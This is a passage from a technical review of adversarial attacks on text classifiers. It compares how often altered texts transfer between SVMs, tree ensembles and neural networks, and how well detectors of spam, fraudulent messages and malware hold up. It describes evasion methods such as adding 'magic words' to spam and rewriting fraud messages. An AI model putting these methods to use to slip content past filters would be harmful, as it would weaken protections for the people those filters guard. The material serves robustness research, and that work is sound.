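| RBF-kernel SVM, other features | 5.0% | 32.0% |
| Neural network, other features | 16.9% | 31.0% |

The 1.6% for logistic regression is a reason not to treat it as interchangeable with an SVM. The two classifiers received the same features and use the same scoring formula, yet passages that fooled the SVM almost never fooled logistic regression. This is partly because logistic regression was hard to fool in general. It was also the most resistant target for passages made to fool the ensemble.

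The attack may also have exploited details of one SVM's boundary. When it had to fool ten SVMs that used different features, the altered passages transferred better to every other classifier in the table. Haroon and colleagues argue that an attack fitted to one classifier concentrates on the features that classifier relies on, and so fails against a classifier that relies on others. The more transferable passages were slightly less similar to the originals, so heavier editing may account for some of the improvement.

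The test is a weak basis for predictions about consumer complaints or film reviews. Its features describe style: letter frequencies, punctuation, parts of speech, and common words such as "by" and "and". Replacing one word can change several of these slightly, whereas in a tf-idf vector it removes one word's entry and may add another. The neural networks were multilayer perceptrons, which take a fixed list of numbers and have no convolutional filters or max pooling. The test set was also small. With 45 authors, about 15 passages each and a fifth held out, it contained at most about 135 passages, so 1.6% is about two passages.

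Transfer can be much stronger in related tasks. *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) describes word replacements that reduced the performance of classifiers that infer facts about an author to below chance. The replacements were made without access to those classifiers or their data. Performance below chance means that the changes pushed predictions towards wrong answers as well as removing evidence.

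### Tokenisation and network architecture

Yuan and colleagues made a much broader comparison of 63 neural networks, examining how architecture, tokenisation, word embeddings and network size affect transfer. Texts altered to fool CNNs also fooled LSTMs 34.3% of the time and BERT-type networks 16.9% of the time. Tokenisation, the way a program divides text into units such as words, pieces of words or characters, mattered more than architecture.

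The difference between 34.3% and 16.9% is not enough on its own to establish this, because BERT differs from a word-level CNN in its architecture, in its pretraining and in splitting unfamiliar words into shorter pieces.

The Yelp results of Kuleshov and colleagues help to separate the effect of architecture from that of tokenisation. Texts altered to fool the word-level CNN did 20% of the possible damage to the LSTM, a word-level model with a different architecture, but only 11% to the character-level CNN. The word-level CNN also lost more accuracy on texts altered to fool naive Bayes, a linear word-level classifier, than on texts altered to fool the character-level CNN, so it shared more of its weakness with the linear model. The character-level CNN was also much deeper, so tokenisation may not be the only cause.

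The same word replacement can change a classifier's input in different ways, depending on how the text is tokenised. A rare synonym or a misspelling may be outside a word-level classifier's vocabulary, but a subword network still receives familiar fragments of the synonym, and a character-level network receives nearly the same letters when "awful" is misspelled as "awfull".

If the same ranking held beyond neural networks, altered texts should transfer more easily between an SVM and boosted trees that share a tf-idf vector than from either to a CNN with embeddings. The authorship test gives little support for this. Passages made to fool the single SVM misled six other classifiers with the same features 10% of the time on average, and four with different features 12% of the time. Ordinary errors may inflate the second average, because Haroon and colleagues counted every altered passage that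 the target mislabelled, whether or not the alteration caused the error. Even so, sharing features was clearly not enough to make attacks on the SVM transfer well.

### Newer attacks on word-level CNNs

Later attacks transfer far more often than the 17% and 34% that Yuan and colleagues found for texts made to fool CNNs. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports a success rate above 80% when texts altered to fool either a CNN or a BERT-based classifier were tested on the other. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached 64% to 99% against a CNN with texts first made to fool a combination of BERT, two related models and an LSTM.

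The attack by Liu and colleagues first gives the four networks several different sets of weights, so that some versions of a text mainly target one network and some another. For each set of weights, it replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words that matter least until the text is back within the limit. Finally, it changes some of the substitutes again, tests the results on the four networks, and favours versions that remain damaging, because a version that works only with one exact combination of words is less likely to fool an unseen network.

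| Attack on the CNN | Film-review sentences | News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on the combined networks | 22.2% | 16.3% | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| Word-replacement rules from the combined networks | 45.6% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 57.7% |
| SEP-Attack | 75.9% | 63.7% | 82.9% | 98.8% |
| Best direct attack with 100 queries | 71.9% | 49.2% | 62.0% | 56.9% |

These figures do not have the same meaning as the earlier transfer rates, because Liu and colleagues allowed ten attempts per text and counted a success if any of them fooled the CNN. Suppose that each attempt on a news text had the same independent chance p of succeeding. Then

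1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.637

which gives a p of about 10%. Versions of the same text probably tend to succeed or fail together, in which case the average version must have succeeded more often than that. The rate for a single attempt therefore lies somewhere between 10% and 64%, a range that includes both of the rates that Yuan and colleagues found for texts made to fool CNNs.

Dividing transferred damage by direct damage measures a shared weakness only if the direct attack is close to the strongest possible. On all four datasets, texts made without access to the CNN fooled it more often than any direct attack with 100 queries, so the ratio would exceed 100%. Li and colleagues and Kuleshov and colleagues used much less restricted direct attacks, so the ratios from their tests are more informative.

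SEP-Attack also succeeded about as often against the LSTM and BERT (63% and 59% on news, for example) as against the CNN, so its results give little reason to think that CNNs are unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks. The results don't cover linear classifiers. An attack designed to fool several dissimilar networks might transfer to an SVM better than the attacks of 2018 and 2021 did, but that would need to be tested.

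Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, took 1,000 texts altered to fool a word-level CNN and tried them on an LSTM and three close variants of the CNN. One variant had an extra convolutional layer, one an extra fully connected layer, and one a different non-linear function. Their attack, which can replace phrases such as "high school" as a unit, transferred better than the older attacks in the comparison. However, most of the targets were too similar to the source CNN for the results to reveal much about differences between model families.

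Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (June 2026) tested an evolutionary attack on a word-level CNN, an LSTM and BERT in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. On film-review sentences, the attack lowered the CNN's accuracy from 77% to 6%, the LSTM's from 78% to 7% and BERT's from 84% to 20%. On news, their accuracy fell to 57%, 62% and 73% respectively. The researchers ran the attack separately on each network, so these figures show that all three are vulnerable but do not measure how often a text altered to fool one network also fools another. The attack changed about a fifth of the words in the film-review sentences, sometimes ungrammatically, for example by replacing "the" with "per".

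The target that looks weakest can also depend on the dataset. In October 2026, *DecisionRobust* reported results for 10,093 altered inputs made to fool one model and passed unchanged to five others. After checks on the correct labels, OpenJEV was the easiest of these five to fool on the PromptShield dataset and the hardest on the question set MMLU. None of the five was a boosted-tree classifier, an SVM or a word-level CNN. But the reversal is a reason for caution about the linear and convolutional classifiers too, since the naive Bayes test used only Yelp reviews and the SVM test used only one small collection of essays.

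## Evidence on decision trees

Transfer tests have included decision trees less often than linear classifiers or neural networks. Most tests that include trees use a single tree or a random forest, not boosted trees, and several of the most detailed use images or mobile apps instead of text. Moving one feature across a threshold can change a single tree's prediction, but an attack on a forest has to change the outcome of the trees' vote, and an attack on boosted trees has to reverse the sign of the sum of the trees' outputs. A result for one of these three models may therefore not hold for the others.

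### A single tree on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues came closest to comparing all three model families, although they used a single tree and worked with images. They trained a decision tree, a linear SVM, a convolutional network, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 50,000 handwritten digits. They altered test images to fool each classifier, then tried those images on the others.

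The tree was the most vulnerable target overall. It mislabelled between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on the source model, while the convolutional network mislabelled between 0.82% and 38.27%. However, the SVM mislabelled more of the images made against logistic regression than the tree did (91.43% compared with 87.42%). The published matrix includes direct attacks, in which the source and target are the same model, so one end of each range may not be a transfer result.

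The attack on logistic regression shifts every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the error)

Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and ε was 0.25. A tree may test only a dozen or so pixels on the way to a leaf, but this attack changes every pixel, and it can push a tested pixel across any threshold within 0.25 of its original value.

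High transfer to the tree is therefore weak evidence that it shares the weaknesses of logistic regression. Another result from the same study suggests that the tree is fragile instead. When the researchers trained logistic regression to imitate the tree, it matched only 34% to 42% of the tree's labels, about half as many as for the SVM. Neural networks also imitated the tree less well than any other classifier. The tree was thus both the hardest classifier to imitate and the easiest to fool with images made for another model. A control with random changes of the same size would show how much of the 87.42% is due to fragility, but the researchers do not report one.

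Transfer from the tree is not comparable with transfer from the other models, because the attack on the tree works differently. The attack starts at the leaf that the image reaches, goes up one comparison, and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different label. If it finds one, it changes only the pixels tested on the path to that leaf. Otherwise, it goes up another level. With text, a complaint might reach a "loan" leaf because it contains "mortgage" and "lender". If the neighbouring leaf, for complaints with "mortgage" but without "lender", is labelled "card", removing "lender" changes the prediction to "card".

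The average change was 1.05% for images made against the tree and 11.5% for those made against logistic regression, the SVM and the network. If these are percentages of the largest possible change to a 784-pixel image, they equal turning about 8 and 90 pixels, respectively, from black to white. The images made against the tree are therefore a much easier test for the other classifiers. Images made against one logistic regression transferred to logistic regressions trained on other samples over 94% of the time. The rate was lower between trees, but this may be because the attack on the trees changed the images too little.

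### Random forests on digits and Android apps

Changing one tree's vote is rarely enough to change a forest's prediction, but Demontis and colleagues found that whether this protects forests from such attacks depends on the data. They trained forests of 30 trees to distinguish images of 8s from 9s, then tested them on images altered to fool SVMs, neural networks and other classifiers that have gradients. For most of these classifiers, small changes made to fool them also fooled the forests.

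One tree the researchers examined tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the tree's prediction changed from 9 to 8. Training picks thresholds from values in the data, so a threshold can end up this close to black if the pixel is almost always black in one class and bright in the other.

The attacker's limit applied to the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. A limit of 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels lets each pixel change by 1/√784, or 0.036, which is 18 times the threshold of 0.002. Since the attack changes nearly every pixel, it is likely to cross a threshold on every path, and voting gives little protection when most of the trees fail together.

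The forests were much more robust on Android apps. The researchers described each app by 5,000 features that were present or absent, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses. They added up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps and removed none, because removals could break the malware. Adding so few features is unlikely to affect all the trees.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. One of the forests had a depth limit of 59, so a path in it tests at most 59 features. If an attacker adds 30 features at random, the chance that at least one is on a given path is at most about

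1 − (1 − 59/5000)³⁰ = 30%

If the 30 trees were independent, an attack would have less than a 1% chance of touching more than half of them. Real attacks do better because they target features that matter to the source model, and the trees may test the same features. However, a tree that the attack touches may still vote as before.

A forest does not always resist adversarial examples that contain only a few edits. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) altered loan applications until a neural network changed its decision, then tested the altered applications on a forest of 100 trees. Among applications on which the two classifiers had agreed, 86.1% of the changes also reversed the forest's decision. A loan application has far fewer fields than an app has features, so each change affects a larger share of the trees. The changes were also meant to explain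 the bank's decision to a customer, so some may have been good reasons for a different decision, and both classifiers would then have been right to change their answer.

### Whether word counts resemble digits or apps

In most respects a tf-idf vector is more like the app data. Nearly all of its entries are zero, and replacing a word mainly affects two of them. Length normalisation also rescales the other nonzero entries, which resembles the small changes the digit attack makes everywhere. Rescaling leaves zeros unchanged, so it cannot move an absent word's entry over a threshold like 0.002. It matters only for words in the text whose entries are very close to a threshold.

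Replacing words lets an attacker remove evidence, which the Android experiment ruled out. Suppose many trees in a forest begin by checking whether a text message contains "PIN", and treat its presence as a sign of fraud. An attacker who can only add words cannot change the result of that check, but one who can replace "PIN" with "passcode" changes it in all of those trees. A forest that withstands additions may therefore be much weaker against replacements, especially if its trees share their most informative words.

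The Android attack also changed less of its input than the attack on the complaint classifiers. Thirty additions are 0.6% of the 5,000 app features. The complaint attack replaced up to about 50 words in a typical complaint, which can remove a large part of the non-zero entries, where the trees find their positive evidence. The Android result is therefore a reasonable guide to attacks that change one or two words, but a poor guide to heavy rewriting.

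### Spam filters

Spammers often add words instead of replacing them, because a recipient can ignore a few irrelevant words at the end of an advertisement. Gu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Attacks of Generating Adversarial Examples for Spam Filtering*, chose words to add that would fool a naive Bayes filter. One added word lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 55.8%. They then tested the altered e-mails on filters based on logistic regression, a linear SVM and a decision tree. Accuracy fell sharply for all three, and the tree's fell from 100% to 1.51% with one added word.

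The adversarial e-mails transferred to the tree, which lost far more accuracy than naive Bayes, the classifier they were designed to fool. A weakness shared by the two classifiers would not explain this difference. More likely, the tree checks for one of the added words near its root and sends almost any e-mail containing it to a "legitimate" leaf, while naive Bayes weighs that word against everything else in the e-mail. A forest or a set of boosted trees would also do this weighing, at least partly, so the 1.51% is not a reliable estimate for either.

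Another group of studies used words found with an SVM. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) describes the procedure. The attacker trains an SVM on tf-idf vectors and slightly changes the vectors of some spam e-mails until the SVM classifies them as legitimate. From the words whose entries changed most, the attacker selects those that occur only in legitimate e-mails and adds these "magic words" to spam. In the earlier work that Tang and Li summarise, the words also got spam past a decision tree, logistic regression, a neural network and a vote of the three.

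The words used against all these targets were chosen with the same SVM, so the test does concern transfer. But the second filter makes the result less informative about the SVM. Any classifier trained on the same e-mails would treat a word that never occurs in spam as a sign of legitimate mail, and an attacker could find such words by counting, without an SVM.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also tested a decision tree in *Crafting Adversarial Email Content against Machine Learning Based Spam Email Detection*. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that this work included attacks with and without knowledge of the target. Only attacks without that knowledge can involve transfer. The six filters Hotoğlu and colleagues tested themselves were all neural networks.

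*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) compared a random forest with three other spam filters. The data were 4,601 e-mails, 39.4% of them spam, and the filters' only inputs were whether each of 54 words was present. The last column below is the fall in accuracy divided by 39.4%. If the attack altered only spam, this is the additional share of spam that got through.

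| Classifier | Unaltered e-mails | Under attack | Additional spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 30% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 36% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 63% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 72% |

The forest was the most accurate filter before the attack and the least accurate under it. Labelling every e-mail as legitimate would have been 60.6% accurate, so the attack removed most of the forest's advantage over that baseline.

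The classifiers were probably tested on different altered e-mails. Gallego Alcalá describes an attacker who looks for the version of each e-mail that the target filter is least likely to call spam, which implies a separate attack on each filter. The table is therefore evidence of shared vulnerability, but it does not measure how often e-mails altered to fool one classifier also fool another.

The e-mail result limits what one can conclude from the Android apps, whose features were also either present or absent. A path that tests 10 words covers 19% of a 54-word vocabulary, compared with 0.2% of 5,000 features, so a single edit to an e-mail is far more likely to affect many trees. An attack fitted to the forest can also target the words that its trees share, while the attacks on the app forests were designed for other classifiers. Having few non-zero entries in the input does not make a forest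 robust when the vocabulary is small and the attacker can query the forest.

### A forest and an SVM that identify authors

The authorship experiment by Haroon and colleagues, which produced little transfer from one linear SVM, also used a random forest as both source and target. Passages altered to fool the SVM misled the forest 1.6% of the time, while passages altered to fool the forest misled the SVM 26.2% of the time. The test was small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

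Heavier editing does not explain the difference, because passages made to fool the forest scored slightly higher on the researchers' measure of similarity to the original (0.42) than those made to fool the SVM (0.40).

The forest was also the better source overall. Excluding the SVM's attack on itself and the forest's attack on retrained forests, passages made against the forest misled the remaining ten targets 21% of the time on average, compared with 11% for passages made against the SVM. One would expect the reverse if simpler classifiers were always better sources. The attack may have exploited peculiarities of the single SVM, since passages made against ten SVMs at once misled the forest 18.4% of the time.

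The researchers also retrained the forest with different random choices and tested the altered passages on the new versions. Only 28.2% of the passages misled the retrained forests, barely more than the 26.2% that misled the SVM. Much of what the attack exploited was therefore specific to the original forest, and it is unclear how much the difference between model families further limited transfer. If the SVM is easier to fool in general, that could hide a real effect of model family.

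The two classifiers depended on different features, as they must if the researchers' explanation for low transfer is correct. The forest's five most important features were the frequency of spaces, of the letter "a" and of the digit 1, and the shares of the words "is" and "had". The SVM's top five were the shares of the words "by", "and", "was", "in" and "that". The lists don't overlap, and the researchers found that the rankings also differ further down.

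The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Lai and colleagues found that feature lists overlap less when they are made using different measures. The researchers ranked the forest's features by how often its trees split on them and how many passages each split affected. They ranked the SVM's features by the size of their weights, and for only one of its several boundaries. Different features also cannot be the whole explanation, since they would make transfer low in both directions.

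### Fraudulent text messages

The study of fraudulent text messages by Chiuseni and colleagues comes closest to a common test of boosted trees and a convolutional network on text. It compared XGBoost, a random forest and a network with convolutional and recurrent layers (CNN+BiLSTM). The random forest and XGBoost used the same tf-idf vectors. A language model rewrote the messages, following instructions that specified only the type and number of changes. The results contain no transfer rate because the attack was not generated against any of the classifiers.

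The researchers do not say outright that the three classifiers received the same altered messages. If the classifiers did, the results show how each one responds to the same generic changes.

The table gives each classifier's loss in F1 as a percentage of its score on unaltered messages, which was 0.94 for the forest and 0.90 for the other two.

| Change | Strength | Random forest | XGBoost | CNN+BiLSTM |
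|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters and misspellings | Low | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| | Medium | 54% | 46% | 3% |
| | High | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Spaces and punctuation | Low | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| | Medium | 13% | 52% | 17% |
| | High | 89% | 91% | 72% |
| Translated key phrases | Low | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| | Medium | 43% | 22% | 10% |
| | High | 70% | 25% | 27% |

Translation is the closest of the three to replacing words. At the highest strength, the two tree ensembles differed by 45 percentage points, although both used the same tf-idf features, while XGBoost differed from the network by only two points. Knowing that a classifier consists of trees or uses tf-idf would not have been enough to predict its loss.

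With only about 71 frauds in the test set, the losses correspond to small numbers of messages. F1 is

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + f)

where c is the number of frauds caught, m the number missed and f the number of false alarms. If there were no false alarms, the scores under heavy translation would mean that the forest caught about 12 of the 71 frauds, XGBoost 36 and the network 35. The last two differ by a single message. The gap between the forest and XGBoost is much too large to be chance.

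However, there must have been some false alarms elsewhere in the test. Under heavy misspelling, XGBoost's F1 was 0.011, but catching one fraud with no false alarms would give 2/72, or 0.028. For a single run that caught one fraud to score 0.011, it would need about 110 false alarms. The researchers may have altered legitimate messages too, in which case part of the measured loss comes from wrongly flagging those messages rather than from missing frauds.

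Chiuseni and colleagues suggest that XGBoost lost less than the forest under translation because it draws on a broader set of features. The spacing results make this doubtful. A broader set of features should have helped there too, but at medium strength XGBoost lost 52% and the forest only 13%. The bilingual training data could also explain the translation result. A Swahili translation of an English phrase may itself be in the vocabulary, so it could add evidence of fraud for one ensemble and not for the other, depending on which words their trees test.

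Misspellings separated the trees from the network more clearly. At medium strength, both ensembles lost about half their F1, while the network lost only 3%. The network also treated each word as a unit, so it could not have benefited from recognising parts of words. The researchers credit its recurrent layer with using the words that remained intact. If they are right, the result may not extend to a plain CNN like Kim's, which has no recurrent layer. The tf-idf vectors also recorded n-grams, or short sequences, so one damaged word could remove several entries at once.

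The study also tested two large pretrained networks, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which lost at most 35%. That figure is not comparable with those in the table, because the researchers used the networks' own attention weights to choose which words or word pieces to alter and changed at most ten per message. This attack is better targeted than the generic one but may change less of the text. In a preliminary test on these networks, the generic changes caused losses below 3% at every strength.

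### Boosted trees and forests under the same attack

The two ensembles also differ on data other than text messages. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested both on phishing data with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. On the paper's robustness index, where higher is better, the forest scored 0.769 and XGBoost 0.372.

The same XGBoost classifier scored 0.977 under another attack, called ZOO. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, explain that ZOO estimates each slope from the scores of two nearby inputs:

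slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

The output of a tree ensemble is flat almost everywhere, so ZOO's gradient estimate is usually zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. A high robustness score under ZOO therefore reflects a failure of the attack, and a study that used only attacks of this kind would make boosted trees look robust when they are not.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* attributes XGBoost's low score to the constant output within each leaf. Random forests also have constant leaf outputs, so this cannot explain why they scored higher. When the researchers retrained XGBoost with added altered examples equal to a quarter of the training set, its score rose to 0.755, almost level with the original forest's. The gap therefore depended at least partly on how they had trained XGBoost.

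Random forests could plausibly be more robust than boosted trees because they normally consider only a random selection of features at each comparison, which makes their trees less likely to use the same word repeatedly. The phishing result and the medium-strength spacing result fit this explanation, but the translation result contradicts it. Results for random forests are therefore not a safe substitute for results on boosted trees, since they could overstate or understate the robustness of boosted trees.

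No published experiment appears to have tested boosted trees on texts altered to fool an SVM or a CNN, or the reverse. The spam studies that tested transfer used single trees, the authorship study used a forest, and the text-message study included XGBoost but had no source classifier. The closest measurements range from 1.6%, for passages transferred from a linear SVM to a forest, to the near-total failure of a single tree after one word was added. This range is too wide to support even a rough estimate for boosted trees.

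## Whether a fall in accuracy shows reliance on a few words

Singh and colleagues inferred from the accuracy their classifiers lost that each prediction depends on only a few words. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- The attack changed only a few words in each text.
- The correct label stayed the same.
- Changing equally many words at random did much less harm.
- The harm came from losing the old words, and not from anything the new ones added.
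- So the predictions rested on a few words.

Experiments often leave one or more of these premises in doubt. More seriously, all four can be true of a text in which no word is decisive.

### How many words an attack needs

Even at its lowest setting, the attack on the complaints changed about nine words in an average complaint, whether or not the first change had already produced a wrong label. The number of words changed is therefore an upper limit on the number needed, so the first premise is more likely to be true than it seems.

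An attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change gives a better count of how many words must change. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended such an attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. The attack develops many altered versions of a text in parallel and keeps those closest to fooling the classifier, and their version can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. They ran it on an LSTM and two BERT-type networks in five tasks, including propaganda detection and fact checking, and obtained 6,503 altered texts that fooled a classifier. Their figures imply that about 2,350 of these, or 36%, needed only one replaced word. They describe one-word changes as the majority, but this share would make them only the most common kind.

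The length of the text also affects whether a change is small. The propaganda passages averaged 22 words, so one word is almost 5% of a passage. In news articles, which averaged 314 words, the attack changed 4.8% of the words, or about 15. The percentages are nearly equal, but only the propaganda result suggests that a single word mattered.

The LSTM failed after one to three changes more often than the BERT-type networks did. The study did not include boosted trees, an SVM or a CNN.

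### Whether the correct label survives

People can check whether the original label still fits an altered text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had four algorithms and paid online workers alter 170 film reviews to fool RoBERTa, a BERT-type network. Other people then rated the sentiment of each altered review from 1 to 5.

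| Source of the replacements | Reviews that fooled RoBERTa | Share of these that kept their sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% |
| Genetic, an evolutionary search | 38.2% | 86% |
| BAE, which takes substitutes from BERT | 43.0% | 82% |
| SememePSO, which matches units of meaning | 100% | 82% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% |

The human attackers did worst at preserving the sentiment, although they were told to preserve it. The researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, neither positive nor negative, so the shares that clearly kept their sentiment may be somewhat lower.

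BeamAttack did much worse in a similar check. Raters judged that 7% of its altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one text about the band Rage Against the Machine, the attack changed "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants". Nearly all the rated texts came from the fact-checking task and targeted RoBERTa. Preserving meaning is unusually hard in that task, because a single new noun can make a true claim false, while a film review usually expresses its opinion several times.

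How much of a fall in accuracy is real depends heavily on these rates. The SVM trained on complaints lost 26 points under the strongest search. At TextFooler's rate, 7% of the SVM's new errors would actually be correct answers to the altered complaints, so about 2 of those points would be spurious. At the human attackers' rate of 42%, about 11 would be. Neither rate was measured on complaints, so the right correction is unknown.

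However, a change in the correct label undermines the claim that the classifier made a mistake, but not the claim that it relied on the word. If an attacker changes "mortgage" to "credit card" and the classifier's answer changes from "loan" to "card", the classifier clearly used that word, as a human reader would. The second premise is needed only for the stronger claim that the classifier relies too much on a few words.

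One of the film reviews illustrates excessive reliance on a few words. It complained about "one of the dullest movies", and in the published excerpt TextFooler changed only one word, replacing "dullest" with "neatest". Although the two words are not synonyms, raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because of everything else it said. The correct label was therefore still negative, but RoBERTa labelled the review positive.

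### What the new words add

Replacing a word removes the evidence it provided and adds the evidence of the substitute. Yuan and colleagues published figures that can be used to separate these two effects for a news story that began "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings update". They replaced "Storage" with each of eight substitutes and recorded the fall in the correct label's log likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the network gave that label.

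In one word-level network, replacing "Storage" with any of five substitutes, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", lowered the score by exactly 0.58, probably because all five were outside the network's vocabulary and it treated them as the same unknown word. Replacing it with "depot" lowered the score by 2.12. If so, losing "Storage" accounts for 0.58 of that fall, and the other 1.54 comes from what "depot" added. Someone who saw only the total would greatly overestimate how much the network had relied on "Storage".

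Attacks that choose substitutes for their effect on the classifier make this problem worse. BeamAttack has a language model propose words that fit the sentence, then favours those that change the classifier's output most. Fazla and colleagues found that it inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. They suggest that "advertisement" signalled commercial intent and "facts" factual content. If so, many of the one-word successes depended on what the classifier associated with the inserted word, and the removed word may have mattered little.

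A classifier that changes its label because of a single inserted word is too sensitive to single words, but that is a different fault from relying on a few words in the original text. The original prediction cannot have relied on "advertisement" if the original text did not contain it. To measure what the prediction did rely on, an experimenter can replace the original word with a neutral placeholder and compare the resulting loss in accuracy with the loss from the actual substitute.

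### A close decision without a decisive word

Deleting words adds no new evidence to the text, but a resulting fall in accuracy still doesn't show that a classifier relies on a few words. Suppose a linear SVM with no constant term scores a complaint of 60 different words, and a score of zero or more means "loan". If 31 words add 0.1 each and 29 subtract 0.1 each, the score is 0.2. Deleting any three of the 31 supporting words lowers it to −0.1 and changes the label, even though all 31 contribute equally and none is decisive.

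In a complaint whose score is concentrated in one word, that word adds 2.0, another 30 words add 0.02 each and 29 subtract 0.02 each, for a total of 2.02. Deleting the strongest word removes 99% of the score but leaves 0.02, so the label stays the same until the attacker deletes two more supporting words.

| | Balanced complaint | Concentrated complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.2 | 2.02 |
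| Score without the strongest word | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Score without the three strongest words | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Chance that deleting three random words changes the label | 13% | 1% |
| Chance that deleting three random supporting words changes it | 100% | 10% |

An ideal deletion attack has to delete three words in both cases, so a test that records only labels cannot distinguish the two complaints. The decision on the balanced complaint is close because the evidence for each label nearly cancels out, while the decision on the concentrated complaint is clear but depends almost entirely on one word.

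Comparing the attack with random deletions, the usual control, doesn't show whether a model relies on a few words. Three random deletions change the label of the balanced complaint only 13% of the time, compared with 100% for the attack, because they remove words that oppose the label as well as words that support it. A better control would delete words chosen at random from those that support the current label. These deletions change the label of the balanced complaint as often as the attack does, but in the concentrated complaint they usually miss the one word the label depends on.

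Singh and colleagues could reply that few real complaints are so finely balanced. Deleting 30% of the balanced complaint's words at random (18 words) would change its label 25% of the time. When Singh and colleagues replaced 30% of the words in real complaints at random, their SVM and their trees each lost only two points of accuracy. Replacement may do less harm than deletion, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of those complaints were not so finely balanced.

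This reply does not apply to a slightly less balanced complaint. If 35 words each add 0.1 to the score and 25 each subtract 0.1, the score is 1.0, and deleting 18 random words changes the label only about 1% of the time. An attack that deletes only supporting words needs to remove 11, or 18% of the complaint. A targeted attack well within the 30% limit can therefore change the label of a complaint that withstands random changes, even though no word counts for more than any other.

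### Measures of concentration

A direct way to measure reliance on a few words is to calculate how much of the evidence the strongest words hold. If r₁ is the largest contribution in a text by absolute size, r₂ the next largest, and so on down to rₘ, the share held by the top k is

F(k) = (|r₁| + … + |rₖ|) / (|r₁| + … + |rₘ|)

For a linear classifier, a word's contribution is its weight times its entry in the vector. The three strongest words account for 5% of the evidence in the balanced complaint and 64% in the concentrated one. Dividing by the net score instead would give 150% for the balanced complaint (0.3/0.2), because the net score is small whenever the evidence on the two sides nearly cancels.

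Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, used this formula, which they took from earlier work that includes Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. To avoid having to choose k, they combine all the shares into one measure of evenness:

E = 2/(m − 1) × [m − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(m))]

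E is 1 if all the contributions are the same size and 0 if a single one makes up the whole total. The balanced complaint scores 1 and the concentrated one 0.38. Another of their measures, the average contribution divided by the largest, gives 1 and 0.03 for the same two complaints, so it is more sensitive to a single dominant word.

Losing one feature can matter even when its share of the total weight looks modest. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, generated artificial examples with 20 features, using a rule that gave one feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. They trained an ordinary linear SVM on these examples, and its error rate rose steadily as they set the feature weighted 5 to zero in a growing share of the test examples. Here the loss of accuracy does show reliance on one feature, because the researchers built that reliance into the examples.

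Yet that feature holds only 5/(5 + 19 × 2), or 12%, of the total weight. It matters so much because no other feature supports the same label. It therefore helps to report, along with F(k), the top words' share of the supporting evidence alone. For the strongest word, that share is 3% in the balanced complaint and 77% in the concentrated one.

Globerson and Roweis also proposed a remedy, a linear classifier that prepares for the worst deletion of K features from each training example. If s is the largest total contribution that any K features make to the correct label, training minimises

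max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

summed over the examples, plus the usual penalty on large weights, where y is +1 or −1 according to the correct label. An ordinary SVM uses the same formula without s. With K set to 1, the error rate of the new classifier stayed roughly constant however often the important feature was missing.

s measures vulnerability more than concentration, because subtracting it from the score gives what would remain after an ideal deletion attack. For K = 3, the remaining score is −0.1 in the balanced complaint and −0.02 in the concentrated one, although s is 0.3 in the first and 2.04 in the second.

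### Whether even weights make a classifier harder to fool

Melis and colleagues tested the link between evenness and robustness on Android apps, using five classifiers, including a linear SVM and an RBF-kernel SVM. Their attack added features to malicious apps but removed none. For each app, they compared the evenness of the evidence with a measure of how well the classifier withstood attacks.

On the older of two collections of apps, the correlation was 0.62 for the linear SVM and 0.80 for the RBF SVM. On the newer collection, it was 0.46 for the linear SVM and 0.18 for ridge regression, another linear classifier. Even a correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation between apps unexplained.

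For the linear classifiers, these correlations support the idea less than they seem to. Adding a given feature lowers a linear score by the same amount in every app that lacks it. Apps therefore differ mainly in their starting scores and in which of the score-lowering features they already contain. The correlation may largely arise because apps with evenly spread evidence also started with higher scores. If so, it again fails to separate how concentrated the evidence is from how close the decision was.

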